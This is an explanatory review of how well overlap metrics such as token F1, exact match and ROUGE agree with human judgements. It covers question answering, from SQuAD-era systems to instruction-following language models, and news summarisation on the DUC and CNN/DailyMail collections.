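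Some of the researchers' examples show why F1 and human judgements can differ. Raters rejected the pairing of "O notation" with "Big O notation", which has an F1 of 0.80, and of "June" with "every June", which has an F1 of 0.67. When asked what a Turing machine emulates in the most basic sense, one system answered "a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer". The reference was "a computer", so F1 is only 0.25, but the researchers consider the longer answer more informative.

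A score that only marked answers right or wrong could correlate about as well with the raters' verdicts as F1 does. If right and wrong answers were about equally common, and the score agreed with the raters 85% of the time and accepted as many answers as they did, its correlation would be 0.70. F1's correlations were 0.72 and 0.69, so its intermediate values seem to add little.

Part of the gap between 0.72 and 1 comes from how Spearman's ρ is calculated. The coefficient is lower when a score ranks some right answers above others but the raters treat them all as equal. If half the answers are right and no two have the same score, ρ can't exceed 0.87, even if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. So 0.72 is a somewhat better result than it looks against a maximum of 1.

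Lenient cut-offs also worked better in the newer study by Ho and colleagues, where language models wrote the answers. The average correlation with human verdicts was 0.45 at a cut-off of 0.3, 0.40 at 0.5 and 0.24 at 0.8. All three are well below the correlation on SQuAD's copied spans, although the two studies used different coefficients and samples.

### Comparing whole systems

F1 matched people's judgements better when it was averaged over all of a system's answers, as most published F1 scores are. Bulian and colleagues scored the three systems on all the development questions, including those where the system's answer exactly matched a reference. In the last column, an answer counts as right if it matches a reference or if raters found it equivalent to one.

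| System | EM | F1 | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

F1 and EM both rank the systems in the same order as people do, but F1's values are about two points too low and EM's are 7 to 12 points too low.

This is weak evidence that F1 can rank systems. There were only three systems, and BiDAF is so far behind the other two that almost any sensible score would put it last. The only close comparison is between XLNet and Luke, whose human scores differ by 0.09 points, less than the margin of error of about 0.2 on each. In F1, Luke leads by 0.84 points, well outside the margins of error. A reader of the leaderboard would conclude that Luke answers more questions correctly, but the human ratings don't support that.

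Luke's exact match (EM) score was 1.2 points higher than XLNet's, so Luke was probably better at guessing which span the annotators would highlight. That may explain its lead, because matching the annotators' span raises F1 even when the other system's span is just as good an answer.

Exact matches, which have an F1 of 1 and make up 72% to 90% of the answers, are also a major reason the gap between F1 and the human verdict is small. For BiDAF, they account for 71.6 of the 80.8 F1 points, so the other 28.4% of answers contribute 9.2 points and have an average F1 of 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.49 for XLNet and 0.51 for Luke. People accepted 40%, 66% and 67% of these inexact answers, respectively, so F1 is too low on them by 8 points for BiDAF and by about 16 for the two stronger systems.

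### One reference or several

The F1 scores in the table use every available reference, three on average and up to six. Bulian and colleagues repeated the scoring with only one:

| System | F1 with one reference | F1 with all references | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.3 | 80.8 | 7.5 |
| XLNet | 86.6 | 94.2 | 7.5 |
| Luke | 87.3 | 95.0 | 7.7 |

The extra references raise F1 by almost the same amount for all three systems, so their order doesn't change, but the gain is about nine times Luke's lead over XLNet. With a single reference, F1 is about ten points below the human score instead of two. The close match between F1 and human judgement on SQuAD therefore depends on the extra references, and a test set with one reference per question would probably understate its systems' performance by more than SQuAD does.

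Extra references also help human raters. They judged 56% of XLNet's candidate-reference pairs equivalent, but 66% of its candidates were equivalent when all their references were counted. Even a careful rater may reject a good answer if the only reference is a different good answer.

### How removing exact matches changes the figures

The system scores include exact matches, while the correlations and accuracies for single answers leave them out, which explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. The single-answer figures cover 28% of BiDAF's answers and only about 10% of Luke's.

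We can estimate what F1's accuracy would have been on all the answers. For BiDAF, F1 and the raters agree by definition on the 71.6% that are exact matches, and with a cut-off of 0.5 they agree on 79.3% of the others. Together this makes about 94%. For XLNet and Luke, the same estimate is about 97%. So F1 agrees with people on a larger share of Luke's answers than of BiDAF's, even though it is less accurate on the answers that Luke words differently from the references. (The estimate is rough, because the accuracies come from comparisons with one reference at a time.)

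Including exact matches also raises correlations. Suppose raters accept 50 of 100 answers that aren't exact matches, and a yes-or-no score accepts 40 of those 50 and rejects 40 of the other 50. Agreement is 80% and Pearson's r is 0.60. Adding 300 exact matches, all accepted by both the raters and the score, raises agreement to 95% and r to 0.77, but the score is no better at judging reworded answers.

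Statisticians call this effect range restriction. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* describes a common form in admissions, where researchers correlate test results with later performance among admitted applicants, then treat the low figure as if it held for everyone who applied. Reading the 0.72 for SQuAD as F1's correlation over all of a system's answers would be the same mistake.

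The figure that includes exact matches is more useful to a team that wants to know how often F1 will be wrong about its system's output. The figure without them is better for testing whether F1 adds anything to EM, or for comparing F1 with another score.

### Datasets where right and wrong answers share words

Removing exact matches also makes datasets hard to compare, since different kinds of answers remain in each. In their 2019 study, Chen and colleagues tested F1 on ROPES, whose questions usually offer two options. A version of BERT, a pretrained language model, answered the questions by copying spans of text. Two of the researchers rated 500 of its answers from 1 to 5, and F1's correlation with their ratings was 0.59 (Spearman) and 0.54 (Kendall).

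This correlation is lower than on SQuAD, and rater disagreement can't explain the difference, because the two annotators' ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the words shared by right and wrong answers, such as "tip A" and "tip B".

The sample is also unusual because most of its answers are wrong. There were only two options, so removing exact matches left mostly the wrong one. About 400 of the 500 answers were rated 1, and a score that rejected every answer would have been right about 80% of the time. The 0.59 therefore measures how well F1 separates the minority of partly or wholly right answers from the rest. In Bulian and colleagues' sample, right and wrong answers were almost equally common.

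Chen and colleagues also tested two datasets where a system generates its answers word by word instead of copying them from a passage. They didn't compute F1 for these, but they did compute ROUGE-L, which is similar. On NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the human ratings. The other dataset was a multiple-choice test of common sense from SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language processing. The researchers turned it into a free-response test by using the right option as the reference, and the correlation was 0.57.

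| Score | NarrativeQA | SemEval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.64 |

All three scores did worse on SemEval, although the same type of model produced the answers. Chen and colleagues had expected this, because SemEval's answers are more free-form and often share no words with the passage. One question is why someone threw away the old batteries, and the reference answer is "They were no longer useful". An equally good answer, that the batteries had run out, shares no words with the reference.

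ROUGE-L's 0.71 on generated answers is higher than F1's 0.59 on copied ones, so copying answers from the passage doesn't guarantee that an overlap score will agree well with people. Copying helps when the wrong answers in the passage look different from the right one, as they usually do in SQuAD, but much less when the question asks for a choice between two similar phrases.

Results on two more span datasets also vary. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020), in *MOCHA*, collected human ratings of answers to DROP, which tests reasoning with numbers, and Quoref, which tests whether a system can work out who or what a word refers to. On the test data, ROUGE-L had a Pearson correlation with these ratings of 0.37 for DROP and 0.60 for Quoref, while METEOR had 0.57 and 0.72. On the validation data, ROUGE-L's correlations were 0.48 and 0.71.

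The figure for DROP is low partly because of the answers the researchers removed. They excluded exact matches and every case in which the reference and the candidate were both numbers, because two different numbers always meant a wrong answer. Those numeric answers generally share no token with the reference, so an overlap score would have been 0, in agreement with the raters. Only 152 test answers were left, too few for a precise estimate.

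### Separating answers with and without shared words

In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) split their answer pairs into those with an F1 of 0 and those with a higher F1. They used three datasets: SQuAD; GermanQuAD, a German counterpart; and NQ-open, a set of real Google queries that systems answer without being given a passage.

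Each SQuAD and GermanQuAD pair consists of two human answers to the same question. Two of the researchers labelled each pair as dissimilar, approximately similar or equivalent, and a third settled disagreements. "Joseph Priestley" and "Priestley", for example, are approximately similar. Each NQ-open pair consists of a reference answer and a system's answer, labelled as definitely incorrect, possibly correct or definitely correct.

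For pairs that share at least one word, the Pearson correlations with the human labels were as follows:

| Dataset | Pairs with F1 = 0 | Pairs with F1 > 0 | F1 | ROUGE-L | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 566 | 376 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GermanQuAD | 137 | 288 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| NQ-open | 3,118 | 540 | 0.37 | 0.40 | not reported |

On GermanQuAD, F1 was almost as close to the human labels as the two annotators were to each other. This comparison slightly favours F1, because F1 is compared with a majority vote, which contains fewer individual mistakes than one annotator's labels. An automatic score can therefore exceed the agreement between annotators, and the learned metric that Risch and colleagues propose, a cross-encoder, does so on both datasets.

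When F1 is 0 for every pair in a group, it cannot correlate with the labels. The two annotators' labels for these pairs still had a correlation of 0.61 on SQuAD and 0.64 on GermanQuAD, so some answers without a common word were clearly closer in meaning than others. The researchers give the example of "40,000" and "tens of thousands" for the number of plant species in the Amazon region. ROUGE-L had a weak positive correlation of 0.10 to 0.16 with the labels in this group, probably because ROUGE software cleans and splits text differently and so finds a few matches that F1 misses.

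These figures make F1 look worse than it would on the undivided data. F1's sharpest distinction is between some overlap and none. Splitting the pairs at zero removes that distinction from both groups, which again restricts the range, this time at the bottom of the scale.

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, reanalysed the same data and published enough counts to estimate how pairs with a shared word differ from pairs without one. In NQ-open, 71.7% of their 3,559 pairs were labelled "definitely incorrect", and 95% of those had an F1 of 0. The counts imply that about 80% of the answers with no shared word were definitely incorrect, compared with about 24% of the rest. A score that recorded only whether any word was shared would correlate at about 0.44 with whether people considered the answer at least possibly correct. Among answers that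 shared a word, F1's correlation with the labels was only 0.37.

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus also removed duplicates, corrected wrong labels in NQ-open and dropped vague questions. For pairs with some overlap, F1 then had a Spearman correlation with human judgements of 0.58 on SQuAD, 0.53 on GermanQuAD and 0.41 on NQ-open. The datasets ranked in the same order as before, so labelling errors were not the main reason for the low result on NQ-open.

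A better explanation is that the SQuAD and GermanQuAD labels measure how similar two answers are, while the NQ-open labels measure whether a system's answer is correct. In SQuAD and GermanQuAD, both answers come from people, and a pair such as "power steering" and "air conditioning" is labelled dissimilar even though both may be right. In NQ-open, two correct answers can have nothing in common. For example, the answer to who won the last World Cup depends on the year and on whether the question is about the men's or the women's tournament. Because F1 measures similarity, it should follow the SQuAD and GermanQuAD labels more closely.

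The NQ-open labels come from a competition for compact question-answering systems. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) report that raters found 30% of the answers that matched no reference to be correct. When only definitely correct answers were counted, human judgement raised accuracy by between 18% and 32% relative to automatic scoring, depending on the system. Because the correction varies this much between systems, the errors of automatic scoring don't fully cancel out in the averages.

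Shared words are also a worse guide to correctness in NQ-open than in SQuAD. Bulian and colleagues found that nearly all the equivalent answers to SQuAD questions shared a word with the reference. In Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus's version of NQ-open, about 600 of the roughly 1,000 answers that people considered at least possibly correct had no words in common with the reference.

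## What happens to F1 when a language model writes the answer?

Most of the systems described so far learned from a dataset's own examples, so their answers are a few words long, like the references. A general-purpose language model that receives only a question often replies in a full sentence or a paragraph. Its F1 is low even when the answer is right, and how low depends on the model's style.

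### InstructGPT and systems trained for the task

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve systems on 301 questions from NQ-open, the set of Google queries. Ten found relevant Wikipedia passages and produced a short answer from them. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, and answered without retrieving any passages. The zero-shot version was given no examples, while the few-shot version had 64 sample questions with their short answers in its prompt.

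Two of the researchers marked 1,490 distinct answers as right or wrong. They could use a search engine and didn't know which system had written each answer. A third person settled the 13.6% of cases where they disagreed. The annotators saw only the question and one answer, so their verdicts measure correctness and not similarity to a reference.

| System | EM | F1 | Right according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
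| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

Zero-shot InstructGPT and R2-D2 were right equally often, but their F1 scores were 34 points apart. DPR, which people judged the weakest of the twelve systems, had a higher F1 than either version of InstructGPT.

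Across all twelve systems, Kendall's correlation with the human ranking was 0.37 for F1 and 0.23 for exact match (EM). A recount of the published scores, pair by pair, reveals where the disagreement lies:

| Systems compared | Pairs F1 orders as people do | Pairs F1 reverses | Tied pairs | Kendall's τ without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 43 | 20 | 3 | 0.37 |
| The ten trained systems | 40 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 |

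Of the 20 reversed pairs, 17 involve a version of InstructGPT. Few-shot InstructGPT ranks below all ten trained systems by F1 but above all ten by human judgement. Without the two InstructGPT versions, EM's correlation also rises, to 0.67. F1 was therefore a good guide to the order of systems that answered in the same style, but including two systems with a different style made its overall ranking unreliable.

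With only 301 questions, each human score has a margin of error of about five points. Chance could explain few-shot InstructGPT's 2.7-point lead over the next system, but not its 17-point lead over DPR.

### Why right answers score low

Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, studied single answers. They gave four language models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) a question, some retrieved passages and a plain instruction to answer. The questions came from Natural Questions (the source of NQ-open), HotpotQA (where each answer depends on at least two passages) and TopiOCQA (which consists of conversations). The reference answers average two to three words in the first two datasets and eleven in TopiOCQA.

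The researchers sampled 100 questions per dataset, all with the necessary passage retrieved, for a total of 1,200 answers. Two annotators judged each answer and agreed 92% of the time, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 961 answers and rejected 239.

| Average score | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Token recall | 0.85 | 0.23 |
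| GPT-4's verdict (1 = right) | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Right answers have a higher F1 on average, but half of them score 0.33 or less. With a cut-off of 0.5, F1 accepts only 39% of the right answers, along with 3.8% of the wrong ones. (The paper also reports that F1 rejects 39% of the right answers, but that can't be correct if their median score is 0.33.) These rates imply that F1 matches the human judgement on about half of the 1,200 answers, whereas accepting every answer would match it on 80%.

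To find out why, Adlakha and colleagues classified the 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less. In 61% of them, the model's answer was more elaborate than the reference. For example, one question asks at which theatre the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, and the reference is "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca named the theatre in a sentence that also repeated the question and gave the composer's name and the city. Under SQuAD's rules, its answer has 20 tokens and the reference has three, so F1 is 6/23, or 0.26.

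Another 11% were answers to open-ended questions. When asked what the Watergate scandal was, Flan-T5 described a political scandal that led to Nixon's resignation, while the reference describes secret and often illegal activities by members of his administration. The two texts share four tokens, "was", "of", "Nixon" and "administration", so the F1 is only 0.21.

Other right answers, such as "1939" for "August 25, 1939", were more or less specific than the reference. Some questions ask for a list, but the dataset stores each item as a separate reference, so a model that correctly names several states in one answer loses F1 for every state after the first.

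### Token recall and K-precision

Alpaca's answer about the theatre contains all three of the reference's tokens, so its token recall is 1. The answer about Watergate contains 4 of the reference's 15 tokens, so its recall is 0.27. Using recall instead of F1 therefore removes the penalty for elaboration, but a good answer still scores low if its words differ from the reference's.

Elaboration was the most common problem in this sample, and recall had the highest correlation with the human verdicts of any overlap score:

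| Score | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Token F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| METEOR | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Whole reference appears in the answer | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Token recall | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4's verdict | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The table somewhat exaggerates F1's disadvantage. As on SQuAD, yes-or-no verdicts limit how high Spearman's ρ can go for a score with few ties, such as F1. The limit here is 0.69 because people accepted 80% of the answers. The limit is higher for scores with many ties, such as GPT-4's verdict, which takes only two values, and recall, which is exactly 1 for at least half of the right answers.

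We can avoid this problem by comparing yes-or-no scores with each other. Checking whether the answer contains the whole reference has a correlation of 0.53. For F1 with the usual cut-off of 0.5, the acceptance rates above imply a correlation of about 0.30, so even this crude containment check did better. Reducing F1 to right or wrong also discarded a good deal of its information.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, tested the containment check on a larger scale, with thousands of answers from GPT-3.5, two versions of ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Its verdicts matched human judgements on 80% to 85% of the answers to Natural Questions and on 90% to 92% of those to TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. On Natural Questions, a rule that accepted every answer would have done almost as well for the two strongest models, because people accepted nearly 80% of their answers.

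The check seldom accepts wrong answers, but it rejects right ones over small differences in form. It can't find "8 September 2010" in an answer that gives the date as "September 8, 2010". Token recall ignores word order, so it gives that answer full marks.

Another way to make references more flexible is to write them as search patterns. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven of their systems on old TREC questions whose references are regular expressions, which can each match several wordings. Pattern matching ranked the systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. It underestimated the seven systems' accuracy by 9.9 points on average, compared with about 24 points for EM on NQ-open across all twelve systems.

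The choice between F1 and recall can reverse a comparison of models. Adlakha and colleagues scored their models on all 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, along with FiD, a system trained on that dataset:

| System | F1 | Token recall |
|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

Llama-2 ranks last on F1 and first on recall. People did not rate the full set, so Llama-2's true rank is uncertain. Its low F1 comes at least partly from its long answers, which also have more chances to include the reference's words.

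Recall measures only the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, so adding false statements doesn't lower it. Adlakha and colleagues therefore pair it with K-precision (K for knowledge), the share of the answer's tokens that appear in the passage the model was given.

An older measure, K-F1, computes F1 between the answer and the passage. If an answer of c tokens is taken entirely from a passage of k tokens, its K-F1 is 2c/(c + k), which depends only on the two lengths. A short, faithful answer gets a low score because it leaves out most of the passage. In one comparison, people checked 544 answers against the passages. K-F1's Spearman correlation with their verdicts was −0.10, compared with 0.50 for K-precision and 0.55 for GPT-4.

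K-precision is a rough check for whether an answer adds anything from outside the passage. Researchers have also built dedicated hallucination detectors for this task. K-precision doesn't measure correctness, because a model gets a perfect score even if it copies an irrelevant sentence from the passage or rearranges the passage's words into a false statement.

### Recall with longer references

Token recall did well when the reference answers were a few words long, but an earlier study of longer answers found almost the opposite. *Classification Betters Regression in Query-based Multi-document Summarisation Techniques for Question Answering* (Mollá and Jones, 2019) analysed results from BioASQ, an annual competition in biomedical question answering. Systems write "ideal answers" of several sentences from extracts of research papers, and people mark them on several scales.

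Mollá and Jones compared average ROUGE scores with average human marks for every system entered in 28 rounds of the competition. They used ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4, which counts single words and also pairs of words with small gaps between them. Rounds differ in difficulty, so the researchers also computed a version of Kendall's τ that only compares systems within the same round:

| Version of the score | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-SU4 |
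|---|---|---|
| Recall | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Recall was useless for ranking systems, while precision was fairly good. Recall also did poorly at ranking Mollá and Jones's own five systems in the 2018 competition. The system with the lowest ROUGE recall in all five rounds had the best human marks of the five in the last round and tied for the best in the second. The system with the highest recall in every round had the worst human marks in two of them. However, the human marks were close, usually within about 0.1 of each other.

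Long answers inflate recall because adding words can never lower it. Suppose the reference has 30 tokens, and one system's answer has 30 tokens and shares 15 of them. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. A second system gives the same answer plus 60 more tokens, which contain six new matches, perhaps just common words such as "patients" and "with". Recall rises to 21/30, or 0.70, while precision falls to 21/90, or 0.23, and F1 to 0.35. The second answer has higher recall even though a reader who wanted a concise answer would prefer the first.

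This effect is weaker when the reference is "Ars Nova Theater", because a wrong answer is unlikely to contain those words by accident. The raters' task also matters. Adlakha and colleagues' annotators decided whether an answer was right, and extra material didn't count against it. BioASQ's raters rated the quality of the whole reply, so padding could lower the score. So recall is better suited to checking short facts in long answers than to grading long answers as a whole.

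Precision has the opposite weakness, since a system can raise it by answering very briefly. Mollá and Jones therefore suggest F1 as the safer target for training a system, even though precision matched human judgements more closely.

### Newer models on extractive questions

Ho and colleagues tested whether F1 works better when the answer is in a passage and the models are more recent. They used questions from Quoref, DROP, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the last two of which require several steps of reasoning. They prompted eight open models from four families to reason step by step and put the final answer between two markers, but set no limit on length.

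For the human ratings, the researchers sampled 200 questions and dropped those with wrong references. This left 161 questions and 1,288 answers, each marked right or wrong by one person. The average Pearson correlation with these marks was 0.22 for EM and 0.40 for F1. The best of three language model judges, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85.

The averages hide large differences between the models that wrote the answers:

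| Model that answered | EM | F1 with a 0.5 cut-off | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | undefined | 0.28 | 0.85 |

In all four families, F1 matched human judgements less closely on the larger model's answers, probably for the same reason that it was least accurate for the best system on SQuAD.

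EM's correlation with human judgements is undefined for Llama 3.1 70B because none of its 161 answers exactly matched a reference. The same model matched the reference on 61% of the larger set of Quoref questions and 34% of those from DROP, so a random sample of 161 questions should have included dozens of exact matches. The rated sample therefore seems to contain too many questions on which the models' wording differed from the reference. Leaving out exact matches lowers correlations, as it did on SQuAD, so F1 would probably correlate better with human judgements on a representative sample.

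The average correlation also depends on the cut-off, falling from 0.45 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 0.24 at 0.8. Most of the decline comes between 0.6, where the correlation is 0.38, and 0.7, where it is 0.24. A correct answer that adds one word to a one-word reference, such as "38 years" for "38", has an F1 of 0.67, so it passes at a cut-off of 0.6 but fails at 0.7.

F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 can be almost useless for judging longer answers. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) collected 3,000 answers from five language models to questions from five datasets, and three people judged whether each answer matched its reference. F1 with a 0.5 cut-off agreed with the majority verdict on 28.5% of answers, while GPT-4o's judgements agreed on 83.6%. The correlation between F1 and the verdicts was 0.07.

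The published figures imply that about 42 of roughly 2,190 right answers, and almost none of the roughly 810 wrong ones, reached the F1 threshold of 0.5 for acceptance. Because nearly all answers of both kinds fell below that threshold, the correlation of 0.07 is little evidence of whether right answers had higher F1 scores than wrong ones.

### Results without a cut-off

*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using unmodified F1. It tested short factual questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three sizes of Gemma 3 each answered 100 questions, and five native speakers rated the 400 answers from 1 to 5. The Spearman correlation with the average rating was 0.49 for F1 and 0.37 for EM. The best language-model judge, Gemini, reached 0.86, but this is probably a little high because the researchers had adjusted the judges' prompt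 to match the human ratings as closely as possible.

The 0.49 is very close to the 0.47 that Adlakha and colleagues found for English answers from much older models. Both are well below the 0.69 to 0.72 on SQuAD's copied spans. The SQuAD figures exclude exact matches, which usually lowers a correlation, so the real gap may be larger in that respect. But Adlakha and colleagues' sample had far more right answers than wrong ones, which lowers the highest Spearman correlation F1 could have reached, so some of the gap between the English results comes from the difference in samples.

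Some of the Telugu errors are unrelated to length. For the date of World Meteorological Day, the reference is "March twenty-three" and Gemini answered "March 23". For the regions of India that cyclones often hit, the reference is "the East coastal regions" and Gemini listed four states on that coast. The second answer has an F1 of 0, and its token recall would also be 0.

The evidence on whole systems is more mixed. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of open-ended questions about local knowledge, reports system-level correlations above 0.85 for text questions between human judgements of correctness and the overlap scores BLEU, ROUGE-L and chrF, which compares short runs of characters. For questions about images, the correlations were about 0.6 to 0.8. Overlap scores can thus rank language models reasonably well, even when they are a poor measure of single answers.

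They do less well when the models differ in style. Ho and colleagues' eight models all had the same prompt, but on Quoref, Mixtral 8x7B had an F1 of 31.1 and Gemma 2 27B had 72.7. According to the best judge, the two were about equally good, with 81.2% and 80.5% of their answers right. Across all eight models, F1 ordered 22 of the 28 pairs as the judge did, and four of the six reversed pairs involved Mixtral. (The comparison is with a judge and not with people, and this judge was least reliable on Mixtral's answers.)

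### Asking for shorter answers

If length causes most of the trouble, an obvious remedy is to tell the model to be brief, and this does raise F1. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o-mini that changed only the prompt. The test used LoCoMo, a set of questions about long personal conversations.

| Prompt | F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| From the SimpleMem paper | 18.7 |
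| From the LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| Asking for a terse answer | 52.9 |

The paper attributes the whole 34-point difference to verbosity. That is plausible, but the paper gives no human or judge scores for the three prompts, so some of the difference could be because the model was right more often with some prompts than with others.

Kamalloo and colleagues' results can separate the two effects, because people marked the answers from both versions of InstructGPT. Adding 64 examples of short answers to the prompt raised F1 by 23 points but the human score by only 4.4, so most of the F1 gain came from a change in style.

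F1 was 44 points below the human score without examples and 25 points below with them. For the ten trained systems, the gap was 6 to 12 points, and F1 still placed few-shot InstructGPT behind all of them. This is probably because the trained systems had learned which form of an answer the annotators preferred, such as a full date or just a year, and 64 examples can't cover all of these preferences.

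Another option is to let the model answer freely and shorten the answer afterwards. In *Cognition on Graph* (2026), a language model is given the question and the response, but not the reference, and extracts a concise final answer, which is scored with F1. The paper's new method came first on average across seven datasets by both F1 and a language model judge. But even with shortened answers, the two measures differed on the runner-up, which was ToG-2 by F1 and IRCoT by the judge, and on the winner's lead, which was 4.5 points by F1 and 12.1 by the judge.

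## Did ROUGE track human ratings of news summaries before large language models?

Two good summaries of the same article can share few words, because their writers choose different facts and wording. Yet the first tests of ROUGE found correlations with human ratings of up to 0.99. Later studies of news summaries found much lower correlations, partly because people rated different things than in the first tests and partly because the systems compared were closer in quality.

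### Lin's tests on the DUC collections

The early evidence comes from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), an annual evaluation of summarisation systems sponsored by the US standards agency NIST. Lin cites an estimate that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries on DUC's scale would take over 3,000 hours.

*ROUGE* compared 17 versions of the ROUGE score with the human grades from 2001 to 2003. The table gives the system-level Pearson correlations for the three most common versions, calculated with all available references.

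| Task | Systems | Graded summaries per system | References | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
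| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The correlations are lower for summaries of several articles. Lin suspected that about 30 graded summaries per system were too few to give stable average human scores. Removing common words such as "the" and "of" before scoring raised ROUGE-1's correlation on the 2001 summaries of several articles from 0.53 to 0.87.

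DUC's judges divided one human summary into sentences or smaller units and estimated how much of each unit's content the candidate summary expressed. The candidate's grade was the average over all units, which is a kind of recall against a reference, so bad grammar or a false extra statement did not directly affect it. Lin also used the recall version of ROUGE, and DUC's length limits kept systems from raising their recall by writing more. The 0.99 correlation therefore shows that counting shared words was an excellent substitute for estimating shared content, but not that ROUGE measures overall quality.

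### Why a mixed field and several references help

Correlations also depend on how much the systems differ in quality. In *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, a review of such studies, Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) point out that most test collections include systems of widely varying quality, so a metric can correlate highly with human ratings just by separating good systems from bad ones.

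The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a system's average ROUGE score is its true quality plus an unrelated error. If the systems' quality has a standard deviation of S and the errors have a standard deviation of N, the correlation between score and quality is

r = S / √(S² + N²).

When the differences between systems are five times as large as the errors (S = 5N), r is 0.98. It drops to 0.71 when S = N and to 0.45 when S is half of N. ROUGE is equally inaccurate in all three cases, and r falls only because the chosen systems differ less from each other.

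Extra references reduce the error itself, since people disagree about what belongs in a summary. For *Neural Text Summarization*, annotators summarised 100 news articles and highlighted the sentences they had relied on. The average article had 16.6 sentences, of which 5.4 were highlighted by at least one of the five annotators but only 0.6 by three or more. A candidate summary scored against a single reference gets credit for matching one person's choices and loses it for choices that others would have approved.

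In slides for the workshop where he presented ROUGE, Lin (2004) cited earlier work that found at least five references were needed to reach a stable consensus on a summary's content. In his own tests, using four references instead of one raised ROUGE-2's correlation with human ratings from 0.69 to 0.79 for summaries of several articles in the 2003 data. The extra references made almost no difference for the ten-word summaries, probably because each system had 624 of them, enough for lucky and unlucky matches to average out.

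### Ratings by non-experts

In the late 2010s, most research on news summaries used CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of articles whose bullet-point highlights serve as the only reference summary for each article. The systems that wrote the summaries were neural networks, unlike the older programs evaluated at DUC. *Neural Text Summarization* tested whether ROUGE still tracked human ratings under these conditions.

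The researchers took summaries of 100 articles from 13 systems. Ten systems were abstractive (they could write their own sentences) and three were extractive (they copied text from the article). Five ordinary English speakers rated each summary for relevance, consistency with the article, fluency and coherence. The researchers also collected extra human summaries to compute ROUGE with 1, 5 and 10 references.

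For individual summaries, ROUGE had almost no linear relation with the human ratings. Pearson's r between ROUGE-1 and relevance was 0.07 with one reference, 0.03 with five and 0.05 with ten. With all 13 systems pooled, no correlation exceeded 0.08 for any quality that people rated. When the researchers compared rankings of the systems instead, Kendall's τ between ROUGE-1 and relevance was 0.29 with one reference and 0.28 with five or ten, so extra references did not help there either.

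These rankings are probably per article, which makes them hard to compare with Lin's. The paper reports values of τ such as 0.45 for the three extractive systems. A single ranking of three systems without ties can only give a τ of −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1, so 0.45 must be an average over many rankings.

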